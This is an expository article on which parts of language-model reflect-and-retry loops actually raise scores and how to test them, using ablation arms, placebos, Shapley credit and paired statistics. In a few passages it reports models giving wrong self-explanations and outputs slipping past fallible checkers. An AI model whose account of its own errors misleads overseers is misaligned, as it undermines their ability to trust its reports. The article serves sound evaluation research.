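# Which parts of a reflect-and-retry loop improve a language model's answers, and how to test them

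## The reflect-and-retry loop and where its gains can come from

A reflect-and-retry loop is a way to get better answers from a large language model without retraining it. The model answers a question, someone or something judges the answer wrong, the model writes a passage about its mistake, and it then answers again with that passage in its prompt. Developers use these loops for mathematics, programming, and agents, which are programs that let a model take a series of actions towards a goal. The loop's familiar forms come from two papers published in March 2023. Adding a loop usually raises scores, but it is much less clear why.

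### One failed answer and four components

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5. Christina has invited 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 guests by 0.75, which gave nine bags and a cost of $18. The correct calculation is 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, or $24. When the researchers told the model to review its answer for problems and then improve it, the model answered $24.

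The loop has four components:

- Error identification is the decision that an answer is wrong and, in finer versions, where it goes wrong. Here the instruction to "find problems" came close to making that decision for the model.
- Cause explanation is a statement of why the attempt failed. GPT-3.5 blamed itself for having said that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest.
- Advice is a statement of what to do differently. The model wrote that it should multiply the number of invited guests by the share who will turn up.
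- The retry is the new attempt.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, drew the same line between identifying an error, explaining it and giving advice.

The explanation of the cause in this case is false. The question gives the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, and the actual mistake was allowing for the absentees twice. The advice was still sound, and the model did the new calculation inside the reflection, so the retry only had to repeat "$24". Anyone who looked only at the score would record a success for self-reflection, but the score doesn't show which part of the reflection led to the correct answer.

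### How Reflexion and Self-Refine arrange the parts

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a short reflection based on the score and the record of the attempt. The reflection goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three reflections, and the actor reads the memory before trying again. The loop stops when the evaluator passes an attempt.

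One of their examples comes from AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. An agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first, went looking for the lamp, and failed. In its reflection, the agent explained that it should have looked for the lamp first, noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and advised going there. It succeeded on the second trial. Besides the explanation and advice, the reflection recorded the lamp's location, which an agent starting afresh would have had to rediscover.

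The error signal in Reflexion depends on the task. In AlfWorld, it came from either a language model acting as a classifier or a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the dataset's answer. This is an oracle signal, meaning information about correctness from an answer key or a reliable checker. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) and ran its code against them.

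The best-known result is 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, against 80.1% for a single attempt by GPT-4. Shinn and colleagues were more careful in other experiments, where the baselines also retried. Their AlfWorld baseline restarted after a failure without reflecting, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Their HotPotQA baselines never recovered a failed question by retrying. They also removed parts of the programming loop on 50 hard Rust problems. The base model solved 60%, the loop without written reflection also 60%, the loop without tests 52%, and the full loop 68%. The eight-point gain from adding reflection is only four problems, so it is only weak evidence that reflection mattered there.

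*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model for every step. With a separate prompt for each step, the model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, for at most four rounds. The example prompts are designed to produce feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change, so the model receives the location of a problem and advice on fixing it together. Usually the model's own feedback determines whether there is anything to fix, with no error signal from an outside source.

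Self-Refine improved results on seven tasks by about 20 points on average, with the largest gains where the goal was a matter of preference, such as making a conversational reply more engaging. It made almost no difference on grade-school mathematics, where GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left nothing to refine. When Madaan and colleagues kept the model and the refining step the same but used the answer key to decide which answers needed another look, GPT-3.5 rose to 68.9%.

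### Measuring success over several attempts

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the retry corrects. If A is the accuracy of the first attempt and r is the recovery rate, a loop that retries only wrong answers ends with an accuracy of A + (1 − A)r, which cannot be below A.

The two measures can lead to quite different conclusions. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tested models on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target from a few given numbers. With one reflection and a second try, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 45.2% to 49.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B. The gains are nearly equal, at 4.2 and 4.7 percentage points, but the small model recovered about 4.5% of its failures and the large one about 8.6%.

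Without an outside signal, the loop can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If d is the share of right answers it changes this way, accuracy changes by (1 − A)r − Ad. With A = 0.9, r = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the loop gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

Sampling temperature affects how much a second attempt can differ from the first. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ. At temperature T, it picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always takes the top candidate, so asking the same question again should produce the same text. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), small coding models at temperature zero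 returned a byte-identical program on every retry.

Above zero, a fresh attempt is a fresh draw. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.3 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, so the success rate more than doubles without any reflection.

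The average of this quantity over a set of problems is called pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval. The p in the formula is for a single problem, so using a benchmark's average p overstates the result. If half the problems have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.3, and putting that into the formula gives 0.66 for k = 3, but pass@3 is actually 0.47. Chen and colleagues warn that plugging in an estimate of p from a handful of samples gives a biased answer. They instead generate n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample.

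The formula needs independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Attempts in a reflect-and-retry loop are not independent, because each one after the first depends on earlier attempts. A loop's score after three rounds is therefore not its pass@3, though people often compare the two.

The loop also needs a way to pick out the successful attempt. With 100 samples per problem, a version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose one sample per problem without using the tests, taking the one with the highest average log-probability under the model, the chosen program was correct for 44.5% of problems. Real checkers also make mistakes. If a checker passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, and each attempt is right with probability p = 0.3, one attempt gives an accepted wrong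 answer 7% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts, and stopping at the first answer that passes, raises accepted right answers from 30% to 61% and accepted wrong ones from 7% to 14%.

### Where a gain can come from

The simplest source of improvement is another random draw from the model. A blind retry, which is a new attempt from the original prompt with no mention of the failed one, provides all of this gain.

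A failure notice, a statement only that the previous answer was wrong, can improve a model's next answer without any analysis of the error. A model guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a one in four chance of being right. If it is told that its first guess was wrong and rules out that option, its next guess has a one in three chance.

Seeing its failed attempt may help a model, since it can keep what was good. It may also hurt through anchoring, the tendency to repeat the failed attempt with few changes. Verma found that small coding models wrote near copies of their failed programs in 33–68% of retries when shown them, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

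Generating more text lets a model do more steps of a calculation, as when GPT-3.5 redid the gift-bag sum inside its reflection. Extra tokens can also raise accuracy without any self-criticism. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve each school mathematics problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 70.1% to 80.9% but used 16 times as many tokens.

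Answer leakage occurs when the reflection passes information about the correct answer to the retry. This can happen whenever the model sees the answer key while it reflects. A reflection on the gift-bag problem can leak information about the answer without containing "$24", for example by including "you need a dozen bags".

The last possible source of gains is the content of the reflection, which is what people usually mean when they say that self-reflection works. *SRPO* (2026), a method for training models to reflect, provides evidence for it. Reflections written for the task at hand raised scores by 7.5 points, a generic template raised them by 2.0, and reflections borrowed from unrelated problems did about as well as none. The texts were of similar length, so length cannot explain the difference.

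Two further sources of gains have little to do with reasoning. First, a feedback prompt may contain instructions that the first prompt left out. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required writing a text with 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. Huang and colleagues added that request and got 81.8% on the first attempt, and a round of self-correction then lowered the score. Second, the score may rise because the second attempt puts the answer in a form that the grading program can read. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such format repairs from real changes of answer. In five tests on two large models, the real changes contributed exactly zero to total gains of up to 27.5 points.

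### What a comparison with one attempt hides

Comparing a full loop with a single attempt measures the combined effect of all these sources. Most of them raise the score, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much each contributed. The smallest model in Verma's study solved 56.6% of its programming tasks in one attempt. With up to eight retries, each of which showed it the failed program and the test results, it reached 68.8%. Blind retries raised the same model's score to 74.9%, so the 12.2-point gain over a single attempt doesn't show that the feedback helped.

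Reflection did outperform blind retries in *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models write solvers for hard optimization problems. Starting from the same failed first attempts, retries with reflection succeeded 66% of the time and blind retries 39%. The advantage was greatest where a judge had named the defect in the code. But the reflecting models also saw their earlier program and received a diagnosis based on the judge's reasons, so the gap can't be attributed to reflection alone. Separating these effects requires controls that change one component at a time.

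A developer who credits the whole loop may spend tokens on a part that doesn't help. The smallest model Verma tested generated 5.5 times as many tokens with reflection as with blind retries, and solved fewer tasks. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the gains from self-repair were often modest, and sometimes absent, after accounting for the extra compute it used. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless attributes Reflexion's 91% to verbal self-critique, and compares it with a baseline of 67%, well below the 80.1% baseline that Shinn and colleagues used.

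The part of the loop that produced the gain may be missing in deployment. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's score on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the loop used the answer key to determine when to stop. Without the key, the score fell to 38.1% after one round. A loop can also stop working without anyone noticing. Mirzaei's smallest model, running Reflexion as published, judged all its answers correct and never retried, so its respectable score came entirely from first attempts.

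For an overseer deciding how far to trust a system, the more likely mistake is to take a good score as evidence that the model understands its errors. Shinn and colleagues suggest that people could read an agent's reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. This check is useful only if the reflection guides the retry, which a rising score does not establish. In the gift-bag case, a right answer came with a wrong explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, likewise found that a model's account of its own error does not always match its accuracy in other sessions.

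The loop may also look better to its overseer merely because it has had more chances to get past a fallible checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests and language-model judges both let some wrong solutions through, which limits how much repeated attempts can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often, and that adding judges can make things worse when the judges miss the same errors. It recommends remeasuring the checker's error rate whenever the model changes.

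## Designing and analysing a component test

A component test runs several versions of one loop on the same questions and compares how often their retries succeed. The versions, called arms, differ in what the model sees before it retries. A contrast is the difference in score between two arms that differ in a single component. Most of the work is designing the arms before the first retry, because no statistical method can separate the effects of two components that always appeared together.

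### Choosing the arms

The arms in this table start from a single attempt and add one thing at a time.

| Arm | What the model sees before it answers again | What the step from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | Nothing; the first answer stands | |
| Blind retry | The original prompt | Another draw from the model |
| Failure notice | The prompt and a bare statement that an earlier answer was wrong | The news of the failure |
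| Failed attempt plus notice | The same, with the failed answer | Sight of the failed answer, which may help or cause anchoring |
| Placebo feedback | The same, with text that looks like feedback but has no information about the error | Extra text and the format of feedback |
| Real diagnosis | The same, with a real diagnosis in place of the placebo | The content of the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis plus advice | The same, with advice on what to do differently | The advice, for a model that already has the diagnosis |

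A diagnosis here states where the attempt went wrong and why. To test the effects of these two parts separately, an experimenter can add an arm that points to the faulty step without giving a reason. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) similarly compared increasingly detailed feedback on answers with artificial faults. Compared with revising without feedback, telling the model only that a problem existed fixed about 3–10% more cases, telling it what the problem was fixed 6–17% more, and telling it how to fix the problem fixed 9–32% more.

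In a multiple-choice test, the model can rule out its first choice only if it sees what that choice was. The gain from elimination therefore appears when the prompt includes the failed answer, not when the model is told only that it was wrong.

The effect of telling a model that its previous attempt failed is easy to overlook. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed attempts to repair real Python bugs. They gave the agent a transcript of the failure, a lesson the model had written about it, or a digest of the test results, each under a header saying that the previous attempt had failed. The plain retry had no header. Because the header alone might have changed the agent's behaviour, they ran a follow-up with only the header.

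Leaving out the placebo causes a similar problem. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translating English requirements into a formal logic scored 9.6–26.5 points higher with detailed corrections than with a generic message that the answer was wrong. The corrections differed from the generic message in length and format as well as content, so the gain may not come from content alone.

The instructions around the feedback have to stay constant too. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, a fixed table supplied standard instructions for that type of failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one, and it recovered 85.3% of failures within five retries. In another condition, the model saw the failed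 program and was asked to edit it, and it recovered only 21.4%. Because both changes were made at once, Aphale and Singh could not tell whether the old code or the request for an edit lowered recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) also combined two changes, moving an error message to another place in the conversation and deleting the failed exchange, and needed a further study to separate their effects.

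### Running the retries

Every arm should retry the same stored first attempts. If each arm makes its own, the arms will fail on different questions, and an arm's higher recovery rate may only mean that its failed questions were easier. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), about a quarter of the runs that entered a retry eventually passed. The paper warns that these gains cannot be used to rank agent frameworks by how well they use feedback, because the frameworks retried different failed tasks.

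Any part of a reflection that two arms share should also be identical in both. If the arm with a diagnosis and the arm with a diagnosis plus advice each generate their own diagnosis, the difference between their results combines the effect of the advice with chance differences between the diagnoses. It is better to generate the diagnosis once, store it, and paste the same text into both prompts. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used cryptographic hashes to check that text shared between arms was identical.

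Arms cannot share a first attempt if one of them changes the first prompt, for example by giving general advice before any failure. Aphale and Singh tried this on 700 new scenes. With the advice, 442 first attempts failed, compared with 565 with the standard prompt, so they compared overall success across all 700 scenes instead of recovery rates.

Retries need a sampling temperature above zero, and it should be the same in every arm. At temperature zero a blind retry repeats the failed answer, as Verma found, so any arm that changed the prompt would have an unfair advantage. Temperature may also affect the result. Aphale and Singh's standard instructions beat blind retries in most settings, usually at temperature 0.7, but in one test at 0.2 the instructions recovered 19.6 points fewer failures than blind retries did.

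The test should also retry initially correct answers, unless a reliable checker decides what to retry. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. On average, blind retries will fix half of its wrong answers and break half of its right ones, leaving accuracy unchanged. A test that retries only the wrong answers would count just the fixes. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts changes from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong separately, as should tests of any loop that decides for itself when to retry. In the arms with a failure notice, the notice is false whenever the first answer was right, so the results of those retries should be reported separately to show the effect of a false alarm.

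A matched budget gives every arm the same number of attempts or the same number of generated tokens. Matching attempts is enough to find out which kind of retry works better, but deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing requires matching tokens, which can give a different answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Planning*, had a model lay tracks in railway puzzles and showed it images of its failed runs. With the images, the model removed the fault 2.5 times as often as it did on a fresh retry, but at an equal budget of 40,000 tokens it solved no more puzzles. Mirzaei compared each method with repeated sampling on a budget equal to that method's measured use.

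Experimenters can often equalise token use after the runs are finished. Aphale and Singh logged every call and replayed the logs under a fixed token budget, allowing a call only if its prompt and maximum possible output fitted in the remaining budget. Their standard instructions beat blind retries by 17.1 points at equal attempts, 15.9 points at 2,000 tokens and 14.7 points at 5,000 tokens.

The cost of a retry includes the tokens the model reads, including the failed attempt and the feedback, as well as the tokens it generates. İşcan gave every arm four outputs per problem, but the prompts that contained failed code were about 1,290–1,480 characters long, compared with 406 for a blind retry. In Ye and colleagues' main study, a plain retry cost about $0.021 and a retry with a written lesson cost about $0.030, including the call that wrote the lesson. Ten retries with lessons therefore cost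 about as much as 14 plain ones. If a report gives both input and output tokens, readers can make this comparison at their own prices.

The scoring rules also need to be set before the retries run. Some retries will crash, time out or run out of room, and longer prompts make running out of room more likely. Ye and colleagues kept such retries in the analysis and scored each one by a final run of the tests. Retries with transcripts ran out of room more often, so dropping the ones that did would have raised the apparent gain from transcripts from 9.4 to 13.3 points.

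For code, it also helps to score with tests whose results the feedback doesn't reveal. Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the successful retries. Three of the 54 successful plain retries failed other tests that the reference repair passed, as did 11 of the 71 successful retries made with the transcript. When these 14 retries were no longer counted as successes, the transcript's gain fell from 9.4 points to 5.0. They added this check after seeing the main results, so it is a reason to plan for the problem, not proof of how large it is.

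### Building a placebo

A placebo should match the real feedback in everything except information about the error. It should have the same position in the prompt, the same headings, the same number of points and about the same number of tokens. İşcan's placebo kept the failed code, the template and the number of bullet points, and replaced the facts about failed tests with generic requirements.

Two common choices for the text are generic statements that would suit any problem and real feedback borrowed from a different problem. Borrowed feedback looks more natural but may still be informative. When Aphale and Singh gave the model instructions for a different type of failure on the same robot task, it recovered 86.1% of failures, about as many as with the matching instructions, compared with 68.3% for blind retries. The borrowed instructions evidently still helped, so they would have been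 a poor stand-in for feedback with no information, though they were a good control for testing whether feedback must match the particular failure.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found another kind of overlap. It studied agents that repeat a failed command after seeing it in their prompt, and used a different failed command as the placebo. Both commands were altered versions of the same correct command, so the placebo shared most of its tokens with the command under study and also encouraged some copying. An unrelated command would have been a cleaner control.

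A placebo can also lower scores. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models continued from a mathematical error given the correct solution, solutions to other problems, or the problem alone. The correct solution raised scores by 22.5–26.0 points over the problem alone and by 33.0–37.5 points over the unrelated solutions. The unrelated solutions, which served as the placebo, made the models worse, so comparing the correct solution only with them would have overstated its gain by about 11 points.

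A placebo can lower one model's score and raise another's. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared plain, placebo and real feedback for models that write software tests. The placebo lowered the score of a Qwen2.5 model by 11.4 points and raised that of a Qwen3.5 model by 4.5. Real feedback differed from the placebo by only 2.0 and 0.3 points, so nearly all of the change came from the form of the prompt. Without the placebo, the study would have appeared to show that feedback hurts one model and helps the other.

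A placebo can do badly because the rest of the prompt doesn't fit it. In Aphale and Singh's early experiments, the recovery rate with a length-matched placebo was 29.8 percentage points lower than with a blind retry. But the instruction at the end of the prompt told the model to use "the repair plan above" and satisfy every item on it, and the placebo contained no plan. Aphale and Singh rewrote the instruction to make sense in every arm and repeated the main comparisons. With the new wording, a placebo that only repeated existing rules recovered 61.1% of failures, against 68.3% for blind retries. The two placebos had different texts, so the new wording may not fully explain why the gap shrank.

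Real feedback should therefore beat both the blind retry and the placebo before anyone credits its content. İşcan made this a formal rule in a later study, *Form, Not Content?* (2026). Feedback that beats a blind retry but not the placebo has probably helped through its form. Feedback that beats the placebo but not a blind retry does contain useful information, but it may only offset harm from the longer prompt or the failed attempt, so a developer could leave out both the feedback and the failed attempt and get equally good results.

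### Dividing credit between components

The table of arms adds advice after diagnosis. That order is a choice, and it affects how much credit each component gets. Take an invented test with these recovery rates, in per cent:

| | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No diagnosis** | 50 | 56 |
| **Diagnosis** | 52 | 66 |

Diagnosis alone adds 2 points, advice alone adds 6, and the two together add 16. The components work better together, adding 8 points more than the sum of their separate gains. An experimenter who adds them one at a time will credit the extra 8 points to whichever comes second. Adding diagnosis first gives 2 points for diagnosis and 14 for advice, while adding advice first gives 6 for advice and 10 for diagnosis.

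The same problem comes up wherever people explain a change by swapping one input at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes it for financial forecasts and uses the standard remedy, the Shapley value, which averages what a component adds over every order in which the components could be added. Two components have two possible orders, so diagnosis gets (2 + 10)/2 = 6 points and advice gets (6 + 14)/2 = 10.

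With n components, let v(S) be the score when the set S of components is present. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, this is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares add when two sets of scores are added together.

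Ye and colleagues ran a two-by-two test of a written lesson and a digest of test results. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of failures, retries with the lesson 37.2%, retries with the digest 35.4%, and retries with both 39.8%. The lesson added 7.4 percentage points alone and 4.4 after the digest, for a Shapley value of 5.9. The digest added 5.6 points alone and 2.6 after the lesson, for a Shapley value of 4.1. The components overlap, so each adds less when the other is present. None of the gains over a plain retry was statistically significant, so these figures are more useful as an illustration than as estimates of each component's effect.

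A component can help in one setting and hurt in another, and its average effect may not show this. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. For an 8-billion-parameter model answering questions about Wikipedia articles, self-reflection had a Shapley value (a weighted average of its effect across combinations) of only +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding it to an agent that already used tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441.

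Researchers should therefore publish the score of every combination along with the averages. A developer who already has advice in the loop and is deciding whether to add a diagnosis needs the 10-point difference between 56 and 66. The average difference of 6 points would mislead. Testing every combination takes many more runs as components are added, because each one doubles the number of arms. To keep prompt length constant, all four prompts in a two-by-two test can contain both a diagnosis passage and an advice passage, with a placebo wherever the real one is missing.

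### Testing paired outcomes

Every arm retries the same questions, so the analysis can compare two arms question by question. Only the discordant pairs, the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong, provide evidence about which arm is better.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example that compares an old and a new method on 20 questions. Both methods are right on 7 questions and both are wrong on 4. Only the new method is right on 8, and only the old one is right on 1. The new method's accuracy is therefore higher by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points.

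McNemar's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine discordant pairs would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, of which one has no heads and nine have exactly one, so the chance of one head or fewer is 10/512. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives p = 20/512 ≈ 0.039. In general, with b and c for the two discordant counts,

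p = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binomial(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]},

which is the form in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026).

The p-value depends on how many questions changed in each direction, not just on the size of the gain. If the new method had fixed 13 questions and broken 6, it would still be ahead by 35 points, but p would be about 0.17. With five or fewer discordant pairs, p cannot fall below 0.05 even if they all favour the same method. Six pairs all in one direction give 0.031. A common shortcut compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, but in the 8-to-1 case it gives 0.020, half the exact value. The exact calculation is instant on a computer, so there is little reason to use the approximation when counts are small.

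McNemar's test is valid only if discordant pairs can favour either arm. A loop that retries only wrong answers can never do worse than its own first attempt, so comparing the two yields a significant result as soon as six retries succeed. Renze and Guven's comparison of reflections with a single-attempt baseline has this problem. The test should compare two arms that both retried.

### Intervals and multiple contrasts

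A p-value doesn't show how large the effect might be, so each contrast also needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. Each repetition involves drawing n questions at random with replacement from the original n, then computing the difference between the two arms on that sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each drawn question must keep its outcomes from both arms, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

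If several failures come from the same task, the bootstrap should resample whole tasks. Ye and colleagues' 181 failures came from only 52 tasks, and repeated attempts at one bug tend to succeed or fail together, so treating the failures as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. Clustering does not always change the interval much. When Aphale and Singh resampled groups of failures with the same task, interface and scene, their interval for a 17.1-point gain changed only from 9.9–24.2 to 10.1–24.2.

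A test with many arms has many contrasts, and each added contrast makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction limits that probability. With m contrasts, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. That contrast and all those after it count as non-significant.

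İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure*, for example, has three planned contrasts and uses one-sided tests, which check for a difference in one direction only. Feedback with failed-test facts beat bare failed code by 21 discordant pairs to 3 (p = 0.00014). Blind retries beat bare failed code by 25 to 7 (p = 0.0011). The feedback also beat its placebo (p = 0.0041). The thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three contrasts pass.

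In Ye and colleagues' study, the arm with both lesson and digest beat a plain retry by 9.9 points, and the uncorrected interval, 1.5 to 19.1, excluded zero. After Holm's correction across four contrasts, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.17). Researchers should name the family of contrasts before they see any results, because leaving some out afterwards weakens the correction.

A team should also fix the number of questions in advance, because stopping early can exaggerate an effect. In the first 46 of Ye and colleagues' 75 tasks, transcripts had an 18.6-point advantage, with a corrected p of 0.007. The remaining tasks showed no such gain, and over the full set the advantage was 9.4 points and not significant.

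### How small an effect a test can detect

*PolyRoute* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time as about 3.42√(d/n) at a significance threshold of 0.01, where d is the share of questions on which the two arms disagree and n is the number of questions. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the multiplier is about 2.8, so with 1,000 questions and disagreement on 12% of them, the smallest detectable difference is about 3 points.

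In a component test, n is often much smaller than the number of benchmark questions, because only the failures are retried. If a model answers 150 questions and gets 80% right, there are 30 failures to retry. If two arms disagree on 30% of these, the detectable difference is about 28 points, so nearly all of the nine discordant pairs would have to favour the same arm. A test on a strong model therefore needs a hard benchmark or a very long one. *SudoBench* (2026), which compares systems on 45 paired scenarios, reports the sensitivity of its tests by number of discordant pairs for the same reason.

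Some differences are too small for any realistic test to detect. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two models disagreed on 241 benchmark questions, and one answered one more question correctly than the other. A test would have needed about 2.4 million questions to confirm a difference that small.

This calculation is best done before the experiment, with a pessimistic guess at the effect. Based on an earlier stage of the research, İşcan estimated a 72% chance of detecting one planned contrast and an 83% chance of detecting another. If the true effects were half as large, the chances fell to between 16% and 38%. Ye and colleagues had 52 tasks with failures, and estimated after the experiment that they would have needed 106–210 to detect a 7-point gain. Because retries of the same failure tend to have similar outcomes, adding tasks helps more than adding retries.

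Results also vary between runs of the same experiment. In Li and colleagues' study, first-attempt scores differed by up to 2.7 points across three runs of one condition. When Ye and colleagues retried the same 85 failures of a larger model in two sessions, plain retries succeeded 43.5% of the time in one and 48% in the other. A test should therefore compare arms from the same session. In Liu's first run, adding reflection lowered the small model's tool-use score by 0.072, but the average drop over ten runs was 0.040.

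Running every arm several times shows how much of a difference between arms comes from the choice of questions and how much from randomness in the model's sampling, which a single run per arm cannot show. The experimenter can then average each question's outcomes within an arm before bootstrapping over questions, and also report the spread between runs.

A non-significant difference does not show that two arms are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim equality, researchers have to choose a margin in advance within which a difference wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies inside it. In Aphale and Singh's study, matching instructions scored 0.8 points below instructions for a different type of failure, with an interval from −6.3 to +4.8. This would count as equivalence with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5, and they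 rightly claim only that they found no advantage. Ye and colleagues set a 10-point margin for comparing transcripts and lessons with the bare notice. None of those intervals fitted inside it, so most of the comparisons showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

### A checklist for published claims

- Does the study compare the loop with blind retries, and do both have the same number of attempts or tokens?
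- Do all arms retry the same first attempts, at the same temperature and with the same surrounding instructions?
- Who or what decides that an answer is wrong, and will that signal exist in real use?
- Did the writer of the reflection have access to the correct answer?
- Does the real feedback beat both a blind retry and a placebo of the same form and length?
- If the study credits one component, did the researchers test it with and without the others?
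- Does the score include right answers that the retry made wrong?
- Does the reported cost include input tokens and the tokens spent on writing the reflection?
- How many failures went through the retry, and on how many did the arms disagree?
- Are there intervals, repeated runs and a correction for the number of contrasts?
- If the claim is that a component makes no difference, does the interval rule out a difference large enough to matter?

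## Measuring the retry on its own

A blind retry needs no diagnosis and often uses fewer tokens than a retry with feedback, so feedback is worth adding only if it gives better results. In July 2026, Verma compared the two on small coding models and found that blind retries did at least as well.

### Blind retries and feedback in small coding models

The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available coding model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B). Each one attempted the 378 short Python problems of MBPP+ once at temperature zero. It then had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 on every problem it had failed, stopping at the first program that passed. The four arms differed in what the model saw before each retry:

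- the original prompt only (blind retry)
- the prompt, the failed program and a bare statement that it was wrong
- the prompt, the failed program and the test output, which gave an input that broke the program, the expected result and the actual result
- the prompt, the failed program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting

Verma calls the bare-statement arm a placebo, although it contains no imitation feedback. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

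| Model | No retry | Blind retry | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

At 1.5B, blind retries fixed 42% of the problems that the first attempt had failed, and retries with test output fixed 28%. Retries that showed the model its failed program with a notice scored 6.1 points lower than blind retries at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 points lower at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B the difference was 1.9 points and not significant. Reflection solved three more problems out of 378 than blind retries at 7B, but used 2.5 times as many tokens.

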